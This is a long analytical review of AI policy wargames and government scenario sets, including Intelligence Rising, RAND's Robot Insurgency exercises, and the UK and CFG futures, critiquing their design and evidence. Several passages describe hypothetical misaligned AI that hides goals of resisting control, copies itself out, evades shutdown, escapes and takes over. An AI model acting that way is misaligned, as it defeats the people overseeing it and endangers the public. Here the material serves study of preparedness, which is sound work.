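| Rivals stole AI secrets | Teams can research in secret, and hack each other |
| Governments reacted too late | Companies outrun any government that does not plan ahead |
| American policy lurched | Dice decide an election every second turn |

The game comes close to assuming that governments will be slow. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, and a government that can do only two things every two years will struggle to keep up. Players also contributed to the slowness, because they often kept arguing about misinformation while a company was automating jobs on a large scale.

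The broken agreements are also weaker evidence than they seem. If four parties sign a treaty and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that at least one cheats is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). Cheating can therefore occur in most games even when most players keep their word. The facilitator's private question may also give a player the idea of cheating, although a real government would probably think of it unprompted.

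The study finds that nationalising AI companies, particularly alongside international agreements, solves the coordination problem best. The game makes nationalisation look simpler than it would be, because when one of the four teams absorbs another, there is one fewer party to negotiate with. A real government that took over Alphabet would have many thousands of new employees to manage, and its departments would argue over which of them was in charge. The study's advice to explore nationalisation well in advance is sensible regardless of the game, since a government that nationalises in a panic will probably do it badly.

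The rules didn't require players to treat the Chinese government and its company as one team, but the people playing them often sat at the same table and planned their moves together. Players also portrayed China as steadier than the US and at least as careful about safety. Most players came from Europe and the US, and the facilitators noticed that many were much less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Players who know little about a government's internal quarrels will tend to play it as united. One reader made the same complaint about China in Plan A.

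American players also struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an election. The finding that such a change usually disrupted safety efforts therefore depends partly on how foreign players, and Americans who found the switch hard, imagined a Republican president. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that the same disruption was now happening in reality.

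The players' refusal to delay deployment is the hardest pattern to explain by the rules alone, because the facilitator told them they could delay. The victory conditions pushed players towards deploying, but shareholders would put similar pressure on a real company.

### The chip embargo in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World*, published in August 2025, describes a session in Paris that Gruetzemacher moderated. The 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back China's AI. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

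The likely reasoning behind such a ruling is that a country still buying advanced chips would lose its supply if war stopped Taiwan's factories. A country already cut off by an embargo has less to lose and might even capture a working factory, while its rival still depends on Taiwan. In about a third of the more recent of the 43 games, chips were the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, which ended in an invasion to seize the factories. Losing Taiwanese chips slowed AI development in those games but did not stop it.

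A player on the US team can learn from this that a trade measure may have military consequences, but not how severe they would be, because the moderator chose them. The US has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 without a war over Taiwan, though it has not banned all of them. Before the next restriction, a former official could still ask whether anyone had estimated its effect on Taiwan, and a China specialist could answer without believing anything else in the game.

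Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team spent anything on safety that turn. The players continued to distrust one another, and eventually one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape, and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

The nanotechnology is the least useful part of this ending, and a sceptical official might dismiss the whole exercise because of it. The turn without safety spending is more instructive. Players learn more from losing this way than from losing to a bad die roll, because the teams could have funded some research and each player could later point to the moment when they had decided against it.

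Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a "more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". During the game he told them that a catastrophe was now a matter of time, and that they would have a chance if they worked together. So players heard the organisers' opinion as well as drawing their own conclusions. According to TIME, the rules are based on the assumptions that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If those assumptions are wrong, the game will have left players with a vivid but mistaken impression.

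Serving officials have used a similar method. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process on AGI in the White House Situation Room, in which officials played out likely American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

### Did players change their minds?

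The facilitators think the game changed players' views, and that it can change them a lot. They report that players became readier to talk about transformative AI at work, more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and chips, and humbler about their own plans after watching other teams wreck them. Players also resisted some ideas. Many would not accept that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future, even though the East India Company once ruled large territories.

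Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. Their 43-game study did not measure what players believed before and after. CSER says that the team surveys players at both points and will publish the results shortly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues also promised a separate paper based on surveys and interviews. The team does not appear to have published either.

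Those results would help, but surveys like these can show only whether players absorbed a game's message, not whether it is correct. A better test would measure whether, after the game, players could name a decision their organisation had not prepared for, and whether they had done anything about it six months later. It would also need a comparison group that spent the same four hours on lectures, as in the controlled studies of role-play in other fields.

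The game's designers set AI progress faster than their own median estimates to shake players' expectations and keep the politics familiar. By 2024 they found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace had been more accurate. They were less accurate about who would lead. The game is about giant firms, and it included OpenAI only indirectly, through Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

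### Advice for people who run such games

Avin and colleagues suggest that organisers first decide whether they want to teach people or explore the future. In some of the early games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the player's role and find out which questions interested them. This is probably worth the time, since many players have some idea of what a president can do but not what the head of an AI lab can do.

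Players should be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real person would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing. Four teams taking two policy actions a turn for six turns take 48 actions, so about five should be surprising. A game with no surprises is too cautious, while twenty would make it too unrealistic to be a useful guide.

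The debrief should start as soon as the game ends. Players say how well they met their characters' goals, what surprised them, and which rulings they thought were wrong. Avin and colleagues use these complaints to correct the facilitator's own biases. They also tell players at every debrief that the game deliberately speeds up AI progress. Without this warning, an official could easily mistake the game's dates for a forecast.

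Playing in the same room also helps. Online players got distracted by email, made less inventive moves, and were harder for the facilitator to follow across several video chats. The easiest improvement would be to fill in the form after every game, including the die rolls and main rulings, so that someone who was not there could check what the facilitators remember.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed and ran the game they studied, that the three facilitators are alike in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that most players were young, well educated and well off. They would like to see games on single risks, and games that other teams design and run in other parts of the world. A game by people who expect slow AI progress would be particularly useful. If its players also stole each other's research and refused to wait, the designers' assumptions would be a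 less likely explanation for why players did so in Intelligence Rising.

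## RAND's crisis games for American and European officials

RAND, where Cold War analysts played some of the first political games, now runs "Day After AGI" games for officials. Each lasts two hours, short enough to fit between meetings, while a game of Intelligence Rising takes most of an afternoon. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions on nine crises, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. That works out at 13 or 14 players a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of sessions on its web page.

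Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the thinking behind the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They doubt that Washington will deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because AGI's effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect crises to force many decisions, so they want to find out beforehand what officials will wish they had prepared.

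### The Day After format

The format adapts an older RAND method for crisis exercises. RAND used exercises to study attacks on computer networks long before AI agents became a concern. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise whose scenario involved threats to systems such as power, payments and air traffic control, and concludes that such a conflict has no front line.

In a typical AI session, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. They do not have to prepare. Each player defends the interests of an assigned post but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and world politics are much as they are now, except for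 changes described in the briefing.

An expert opens the first turn by briefing the players on the crisis and answering their questions. The players discuss what the crisis means for the country, consider options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and agree on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis, which RAND calls backcasting, to ask what someone could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

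Throughout the game, a notetaker records the questions that the players' decisions depend on, the capabilities they wish they had, and the playbooks they think someone should have written. RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions and write an after-action report.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so players hear much the same second briefing whatever they decide in the first turn, even if they recommend striking the wrong country. Nobody plays the AI or rolls dice. By FEMA's definitions this is a tabletop exercise rather than a game, though RAND uses both terms. The design avoids one weakness of the AI 2027 exercise and Intelligence Rising, where a facilitator can tilt the outcome by ruling on moves. But it also means that a session cannot show whether any action would have worked.

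### Robot Insurgency

The RAND scenario closest to AI takeover is Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. They chose loss of control as its subject because people often describe the possible harm as very large, though it is unclear how it would happen.

In the first turn, an attack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world, and the government does not know who is responsible. The players consider whether to take military action against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems at great cost to the economy.

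The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Most of the discussion in the first turn concerned who had done it, because the players' preferred response depended on the answer:

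| If the attacker was | Players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Working with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about who was responsible would do harm. If an AI was responsible, mobilising would antagonise the country whose help mattered most. Offering to cooperate would give China time to prepare its next move if it was the one responsible.

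Players in all four runs suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. That would help, but a president may have to act before the evidence is conclusive, and in that case it is not enough to know who the likeliest culprit is. Suppose that China and a rogue AI are the only suspects, and give each mistake an invented cost. Mobilising costs 10 if China did it and 100 if an AI did. Cooperating costs 60 if China did it and 20 if an AI did. If p is the probability that an AI did it, the expected costs are

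mobilise: 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p

cooperate: 60(1 − p) + 20p = 60 − 40p

The two are equal when p, the chance of a rogue AI, is about 0.38. A president who accepts these loss estimates should cooperate at a 40 per cent chance of a rogue AI, even though China is still the more likely attacker. Different estimates would change the threshold, and officials could usefully debate them before a crisis.

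The players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was to blame, which RAND calls no-regret options. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These actions could still cause harm. Disconnecting a data centre, for example, could cut off a hospital's access to its records. But an official who thinks AI takeover is absurd can still support these measures as a defence against Chinese hackers, so they may be the most useful part of the report for briefing sceptics.

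However, the players also feared another attack, and said that uncertainty about what was coming next would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. They therefore felt the most pressure to act when they knew least about whom to blame.

### What the players found they lacked

Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players argued that a shutdown switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, presumably because an AI that controlled the software could ignore a command. Two of the groups raised concerns about security and civil rights when they looked back at what the country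 might have done earlier. A switch that could stop every delivery robot in the country would also be an attractive target for attackers.

The players also struggled to decide which infrastructure to take offline first. They had no list, so they started with the sectors that the Department of Homeland Security classes as critical, such as energy and water. These categories are too broad to use for choosing specific facilities to disconnect, such as individual pumping stations.

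In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They asked for backup systems for services like finance, food and health care, and for a prearranged back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives, which they could infer only from its behaviour.

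Some players in every run thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted a plan for continuing AI development during a cyberattack. Mowshowitz noticed a similar pressure to rely on AI in the AI 2027 exercise, but RAND's players felt it after an AI had attacked them. A defensive AI would help only if the players could trust it, and they had just said the government needed a better way to analyse AI models.

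One group pointed out that an AI spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised telecommunications too. This could have undermined most of the groups' plans, because all four recommended responses that depended on coordinating with companies and foreign governments. The number of groups that raise a point is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others worried that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

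Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. This conclusion is the most likely to alarm a reader but has the least support, because it depends on how far the AI has spread by the second turn, which RAND's designers decided. If they had confined the AI to a few data centres, the players might well have been optimistic.

### Seventeen officials among 50 players

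RAND calls the people in these sessions "participants", which is accurate. A summary that called them officials would be wrong about most of them:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
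| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players worked in government or had done so. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one had government experience. Attributing the findings to officials would therefore be an overstatement, and attributing them to serving officials would be a greater one, because the table combines current and former officials.

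The participants in the fourth run were all current or former officials, so anything Smith and colleagues report from all four exercises must have come up in a group without analysts. This applies to the argument over attribution, the wish for a targeted shutdown, the search for a way to counterattack and the back channel to China. Only one group raised the warning about compromised communications, and the dispute over public messaging came up in two, so both could have come from groups made up mostly of analysts. RAND could settle this by reporting which run each point came from.

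RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It started with offices that deal with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Those who accepted were therefore not a random sample of the government, and they were probably more willing than most of their colleagues to take a two-hour game about a rogue AI seriously.

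### The later report on loss of control

A later RAND report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The report collects the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought would matter in a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". This is a broader subject than AI takeover, since a government could lose legitimacy over mass unemployment even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

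RAND ran each scenario about five times on average, similar to the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Pooling the games helps identify concerns that recur in very different crises. It is less useful for learning how officials would respond to a rogue AI, because a player worried about Korean electricity and one worried about an escaped AI may both ask for "better coordination" and mean different things.

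RAND's reports also overlap, so adding up their game counts would count some sessions more than once. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games too, played between April 2025 and May 2026, and Business and Civil Society is one of its two scenarios. A separate RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, which probably include some of the European Energy games.

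Much of the series has little to do with takeover. Players in the economic games warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could help them. They also saw that speeding up AI to keep pace with China might worsen unrest at home, while slowing down might lose the country its lead, and they found no easy way to avoid both risks. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI with an influence campaign and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, that began with the accidental release of a virus someone had designed with AI. Those players' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which would also help with natural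 epidemics.

### Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots

Cyber Surprise leaves its players unsure whether an AI is responsible for the crisis, whereas players in Robot Insurgency learn for certain that one is. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter essay about RAND's report, describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI that finds and repairs flaws in software. As it repairs Chinese networks, American spies begin to lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is behind the attacks but does not prove it. They could also come from an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or from a third party exploiting the confusion.

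Many players argued for aggressive action. They wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought this danger could justify risking retaliation.

The scenario encourages this reaction because the players are about to lose something valuable. Yet China's first step, fixing its own software, is defensive. If LING MAO really were out of control, some of the players' remedies could make matters worse. Sabotage might disable the operators best placed to contain it, and a stolen copy would bring the same AI into an American laboratory.

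A rogue AI was one of the possible culprits in both scenarios. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China once they knew that an AI was responsible, while many in Cyber Surprise, who never learned the culprit, wanted to act against China. The players and stories also differed, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the cooperation in Robot Insurgency may depend on the designers confirming after one week that an AI was responsible. In a real crisis, some of the president's advisers would probably keep suspecting China for much longer.

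Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario that contains no attack. In the first turn, the players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

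The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought they had. Someone who uses the term for software that can do most office work might expect years of gradual adoption, while someone who thinks of it as the beginning of takeoff might expect the contest to be over in months. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted to respond aggressively, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

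The players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or holding back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The scenario did not settle which group was right, so the recommendations may well reflect beliefs the players already held.

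Two Moonshots is a useful caution for anyone who runs such games to warn officials about AI takeover. Players often proposed more investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data, all of which would speed up AI development. A vivid crisis can convince officials that AGI matters without convincing them that it is dangerous, and those officials may want to race to build it.

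RAND has also built games about the AI race. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which national leaders bring AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. A newer game, Breakwater, is about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. In Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind attacked in quite a few games. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents results from the first plays of Breakwater as "initial observations and hypotheses", and early plays of any game can provide little more than that.

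### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The RAND exercises with the largest number of senior officials per session were not about an AI escaping control. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 senior officials, for a total of 45 to 60, roughly three times the number of current and former officials in all four runs of Robot Insurgency.

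In the scenario Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and lets anyone download the weights. The government can pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that is of little use against a model anyone can run.

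The problem differs from the one in Robot Insurgency at almost every step:

| | Robot Insurgency | European exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unknown, then AI agents | Criminals using AI |
| Question that held up the response | Who did this? | Is this a national crisis yet? |
| Obvious company to call | None | A developer the government had funded |
| Second turn | The agents have spread worldwide | Anyone can run an equally capable model |

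The European players spent time debating whether the attacks were a crisis or a routine problem, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. Somani and colleagues had found the same lack of agreed thresholds for loss-of-control incidents. The players also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, and could not decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's own account of FlowGPT's risks, and thought governments could demand better information as a condition of public funding or contracts.

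This last idea is one of the more practical in the series, because a ministry can put it in its next contract without waiting for a crisis. But the scenario also shows why ministers might hesitate to act against FlowGPT. They would have to admit they had backed a dangerous product, and they would damage a company they regarded as a strategic asset. A government that has spent heavily on a national AI champion would face the same difficulty if the company's model were misaligned.

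The European players were clearer than the Americans about what to tell the public. They preferred giving specific, practical advice to those most at risk over issuing a general warning or saying nothing. Such advice is easier to give when the attackers are criminals using known methods. If nobody knows an AI's goals or which systems it controls, officials may have no specific advice to offer.

Some of the measures would help against both criminals and a misaligned AI. In either case, governments need to know which systems are vulnerable and be able to test a model without trusting its developer. In the second turn of both scenarios, nobody can recall the copies. A government that has learned to protect a power grid from an AI model anyone can download is partly prepared to protect it from one that has copied itself.

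Restricting access to FlowGPT works against criminals because they need that access, but it would do nothing about an AI already running on machines outside its developer's control. The police can also arrest criminals, who mostly want money, whereas a misaligned AI might look for ways round each new defence to stay switched on. The European sessions are therefore good evidence of what senior officials want when criminals misuse AI, but only indirect evidence of what they would do about a takeover.

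Across these different scenarios, players repeatedly asked for governments to be able to examine AI models themselves. In Robot Insurgency they wanted to analyse the AI that had attacked them, and in Two Moonshots they wanted to check a company's claim that it had built AGI. In Cyber Surprise they did not know what LING MAO could do or how advanced American models were. The economic games produced the same recommendation. It applies whoever the attacker is, and even if there is none, so it is better supported than anything the players said about fighting a rogue AI.

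### How much RAND's method can show

Some of the findings follow directly from what RAND told the players. After a briefing in which the government could not identify the attacker, the Robot Insurgency groups concluded that they needed to do so. They wanted international cooperation after hearing that the threat was global. These premises are reasonable for an exercise, but the conclusions that follow from them are not the players' discoveries. The players' own contributions were more specific, such as the conflict between mobilising against China and asking for its help.

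The notetakers' instructions also affect the results. Notetakers record key issues, capabilities and playbooks, including those that a discussion only implies. This will almost certainly produce a list of playbooks, even if the country needs something else more. The view that the best preparation is to build less powerful AI would be harder to fit into these categories, though players can raise it during backcasting. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine notes from different sessions, and people then reviewed the result.

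Reports sometimes present players' opinions as observations. RAND reports that players in the Societal Warfare games found that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. But the players, who included law students, academics, RAND researchers and former federal officials, were giving their view of a public that existed only in the scenario. They may be right, but only research on real audiences could show that.

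None of the reports describes a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the players learned from the exercise and how much they already knew. RAND could have given similar people the same briefing to read and asked them to write down what they would need. If their lists had been just as good, the role-play would have added little. Girven hopes that the series will show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To show that, RAND would need to define a good decision and run sessions that differ only in how fast the technology moves.

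Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario and options slightly between the four runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible in an exploratory exercise, but it weakens any argument based on similar results across the runs. If the designers notice that the first group cares about attribution and adjust the next session to bring that out, later groups' concern with attribution is not independent confirmation.

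Small changes to an exercise can have large effects. The War on the Rocks essay *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries, both played by language models. In two versions, the models set their own aims and avoided war. When the organisers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. The organisers ran each version only a few times and warn that they cannot be sure of the cause. Language models may also behave differently from officials. Still, the example is a good reason to publish the exact wording of every briefing and list of options.

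In future runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND may give players a fast way to trace the attack, or better-protected infrastructure, to see whether this changes how they cope. If it assigned groups at random to the old and new versions, it would have a real comparison. The designers would still have to decide what the new capability achieves. If they let investigators identify the AI within an hour, investigators will look valuable, so RAND would learn more about how officials use good information than about whether they would get it.

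The fictional attack takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, and Smith and colleagues published their report on 22 October 2025. Those dates have passed without an AI uprising. This does not count against the exercise, because RAND's stated goal is preparedness, not prediction, but an official who had presented the story to a minister as a forecast would have been wrong.

### Donors and independence

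RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work with its own income and with gifts, some from donors known for their concern about AI risk. The donors named in the report include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on the dangers of AI. RAND gives a similar list for the later report on loss of control, with Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, and without Tallinn. Both reports say that RAND started the work independently and that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. The reports on the economic and Societal Warfare games instead refer to RAND's own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and money from an investment fund. The reports may differ more in their wording than in where the money came from.

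A donor could affect what officials hear without changing a finding. In this format the second briefing largely determines what the players ask for, so the choice of scenario matters more than the editing of the report. Donors who fear AI takeover are likely to support a centre that already takes the possibility seriously, and such a centre is likely to write a scenario like Robot Insurgency even if no one interferes.

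The published results are some evidence that RAND does not simply tell these donors what they want to hear. Players in Two Moonshots often recommended building AI faster, and many in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI or exploit their access while it lasted. People who fund work on AI risk would probably have preferred different recommendations.

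## Sets of several scenarios written for governments

In scenario planning, officials test every plan in every story of a set. The British government, a European think tank, and a Canadian think tank working with the Canadian government have each produced such a set about AI, and all three sets include futures in which people lose control of it. RAND has written many different crises, but its players work through one at a time, and *Plan A* tests a single plan in a single story.

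### From uncertainties to futures

The planner starts by listing factors that matter to the decision and that nobody can predict. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 in 2024. It kept nine that did not follow from the others and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. It left out job losses because they depend largely on how much AI can do by itself.

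Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers, so the planner next looks for answers that are implausible together. CFG, for example, judged that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research. Ruling out that pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and revised them using comments from 20 outside experts. An official can then test a policy against each storyline to see where it would fail.

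This pruning depends more on opinion than on arithmetic. Another of CFG's rules is that, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all its rivals while the US leads China by less than a year. That is true if the leading developer is American, but the rule also excludes a Chinese company with a year's lead. CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered less relevant to policy but not unlikely. The number of futures in which something goes wrong therefore can't be used to estimate how likely that outcome is.

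### The UK's five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the British government's second set of AI scenarios, which it hopes all departments will share. For the first set, in 2023, more than 70 experts helped officials work with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The government did not publish the first set until April 2025.

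The new set separates job losses from how widely people use AI, which makes six uncertainties. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on each, though the document's charts differ slightly from the scores in its text, given here:

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Spread of advanced AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
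| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. The most instructive comparisons are between futures with equally capable AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, AI with the same abilities pushes unemployment to recession levels, while two American companies take most of the market. A single forecast could include only one of these outcomes, and readers might then assume the technology made it inevitable.

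The Government Office for Science's five scenarios include no action by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes.

### How the UK set treats loss of control

Take-Off most resembles AI 2027. From 2029 the best AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls it, and China is close behind. During training the AI developed goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and it hides them. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. People still sign off on major decisions, though they mostly approve advice they struggle to understand.

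The story stops in 2030, with the AI running critical systems but not yet in open conflict with anyone. An existential threat appears only as the most extreme possibility in a short outlook to 2040. This ending suits a planning exercise because officials can still act when the story stops. But it also leaves out how hidden influence would lead to takeover, which is the step many sceptics doubt most.

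AI also escapes control in Open Frontier, even though it is one of the two futures with the lowest capability score. Operators occasionally lose control of systems through misalignment, sabotage or chains of failures among many agents. The rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. A minister who doesn't believe in superintelligence therefore still has a reason to prepare for loss of control. CFG, by contrast, set aside futures in which nobody has solved alignment and AI has not automated AI research, because it considered misalignment a lesser concern there. The unauthorised actions that the AI Security Institute saw in its August 2026 tests suggest that the British choice to include loss of control at lower capability was better.

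The 2023 set had two scenarios about misalignment, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge". The second had a safety score of 4 out of 5, which is oddly high for a scenario in which AI might turn on its makers. The Government Office for Science merged the two into "Take-Off", lowered the score to 1, and added "Augmented Growth" to better balance risks and opportunities. The new set describes the danger more clearly, but in one scenario instead of two.

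### CFG's futures and its twenty policies

CFG's *The future of AI* gives more room to international politics than the British set does. Its five futures are:

- Plateau, in which progress slows;
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate;
- Arms Race, between the US and China;
- Diplomacy, in which an AI incident or strong evidence of danger brings governments together;
- Takeoff, in which AI automates its own improvement.

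Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, the leading company gambles in 2027 on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If the result disappoints, investors leave and society gets time to adapt. If the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. The scenario shows officials who hope for slower progress that it would not necessarily be safe.

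CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses the five futures to choose policies for Europe. Evaluators rated more than forty options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in each future, and voted for their ten favourites, which left twenty options. Public funding for AI safety science rated well in every future, from "valuable" in Plateau to "critical" in Arms Race. Preparing European industries to work with AI was most valuable in Big AI but less relevant in Takeoff, where automation might bypass those industries.

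The ratings mostly measure how much an option helps, and seldom whether it could do harm. Special zones for building data centres are rated critical in both Arms Race and Takeoff, although more computing power could also speed up the race. CFG also warns governments against adopting only some of the options, because many depend on one another. If the options only work together, rating them one at a time cannot show that a partly adopted package is robust. If each of the twenty had an independent 80 per cent chance of adoption, the chance of Europe adopting them all would be about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰).

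The selection also favoured options that are politically feasible and not tied to one future. These criteria are reasonable for finding policies that many governments could accept, but they work poorly for finding a plan to contain an escaped AI, because such a plan would be vital if an AI escaped but have no use in most futures.

### A day of extreme futures in Ottawa

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota concentrate on extreme futures because they think governments neglect them. They report on an exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part.

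The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two answers to whether people can control AI, and three possible numbers of leading developers, for 30 combinations. They chose five, all set in 2030. In AI Stall, progress has almost stopped, and in Precarious Precipice, AI is one breakthrough away from matching people at everything. The other three involve superintelligence. Several rivals control it in Hypercompetition, one actor does in Hyperpower, and nobody does in Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence). Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a controllable superintelligence highly unlikely by 2030, but included the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

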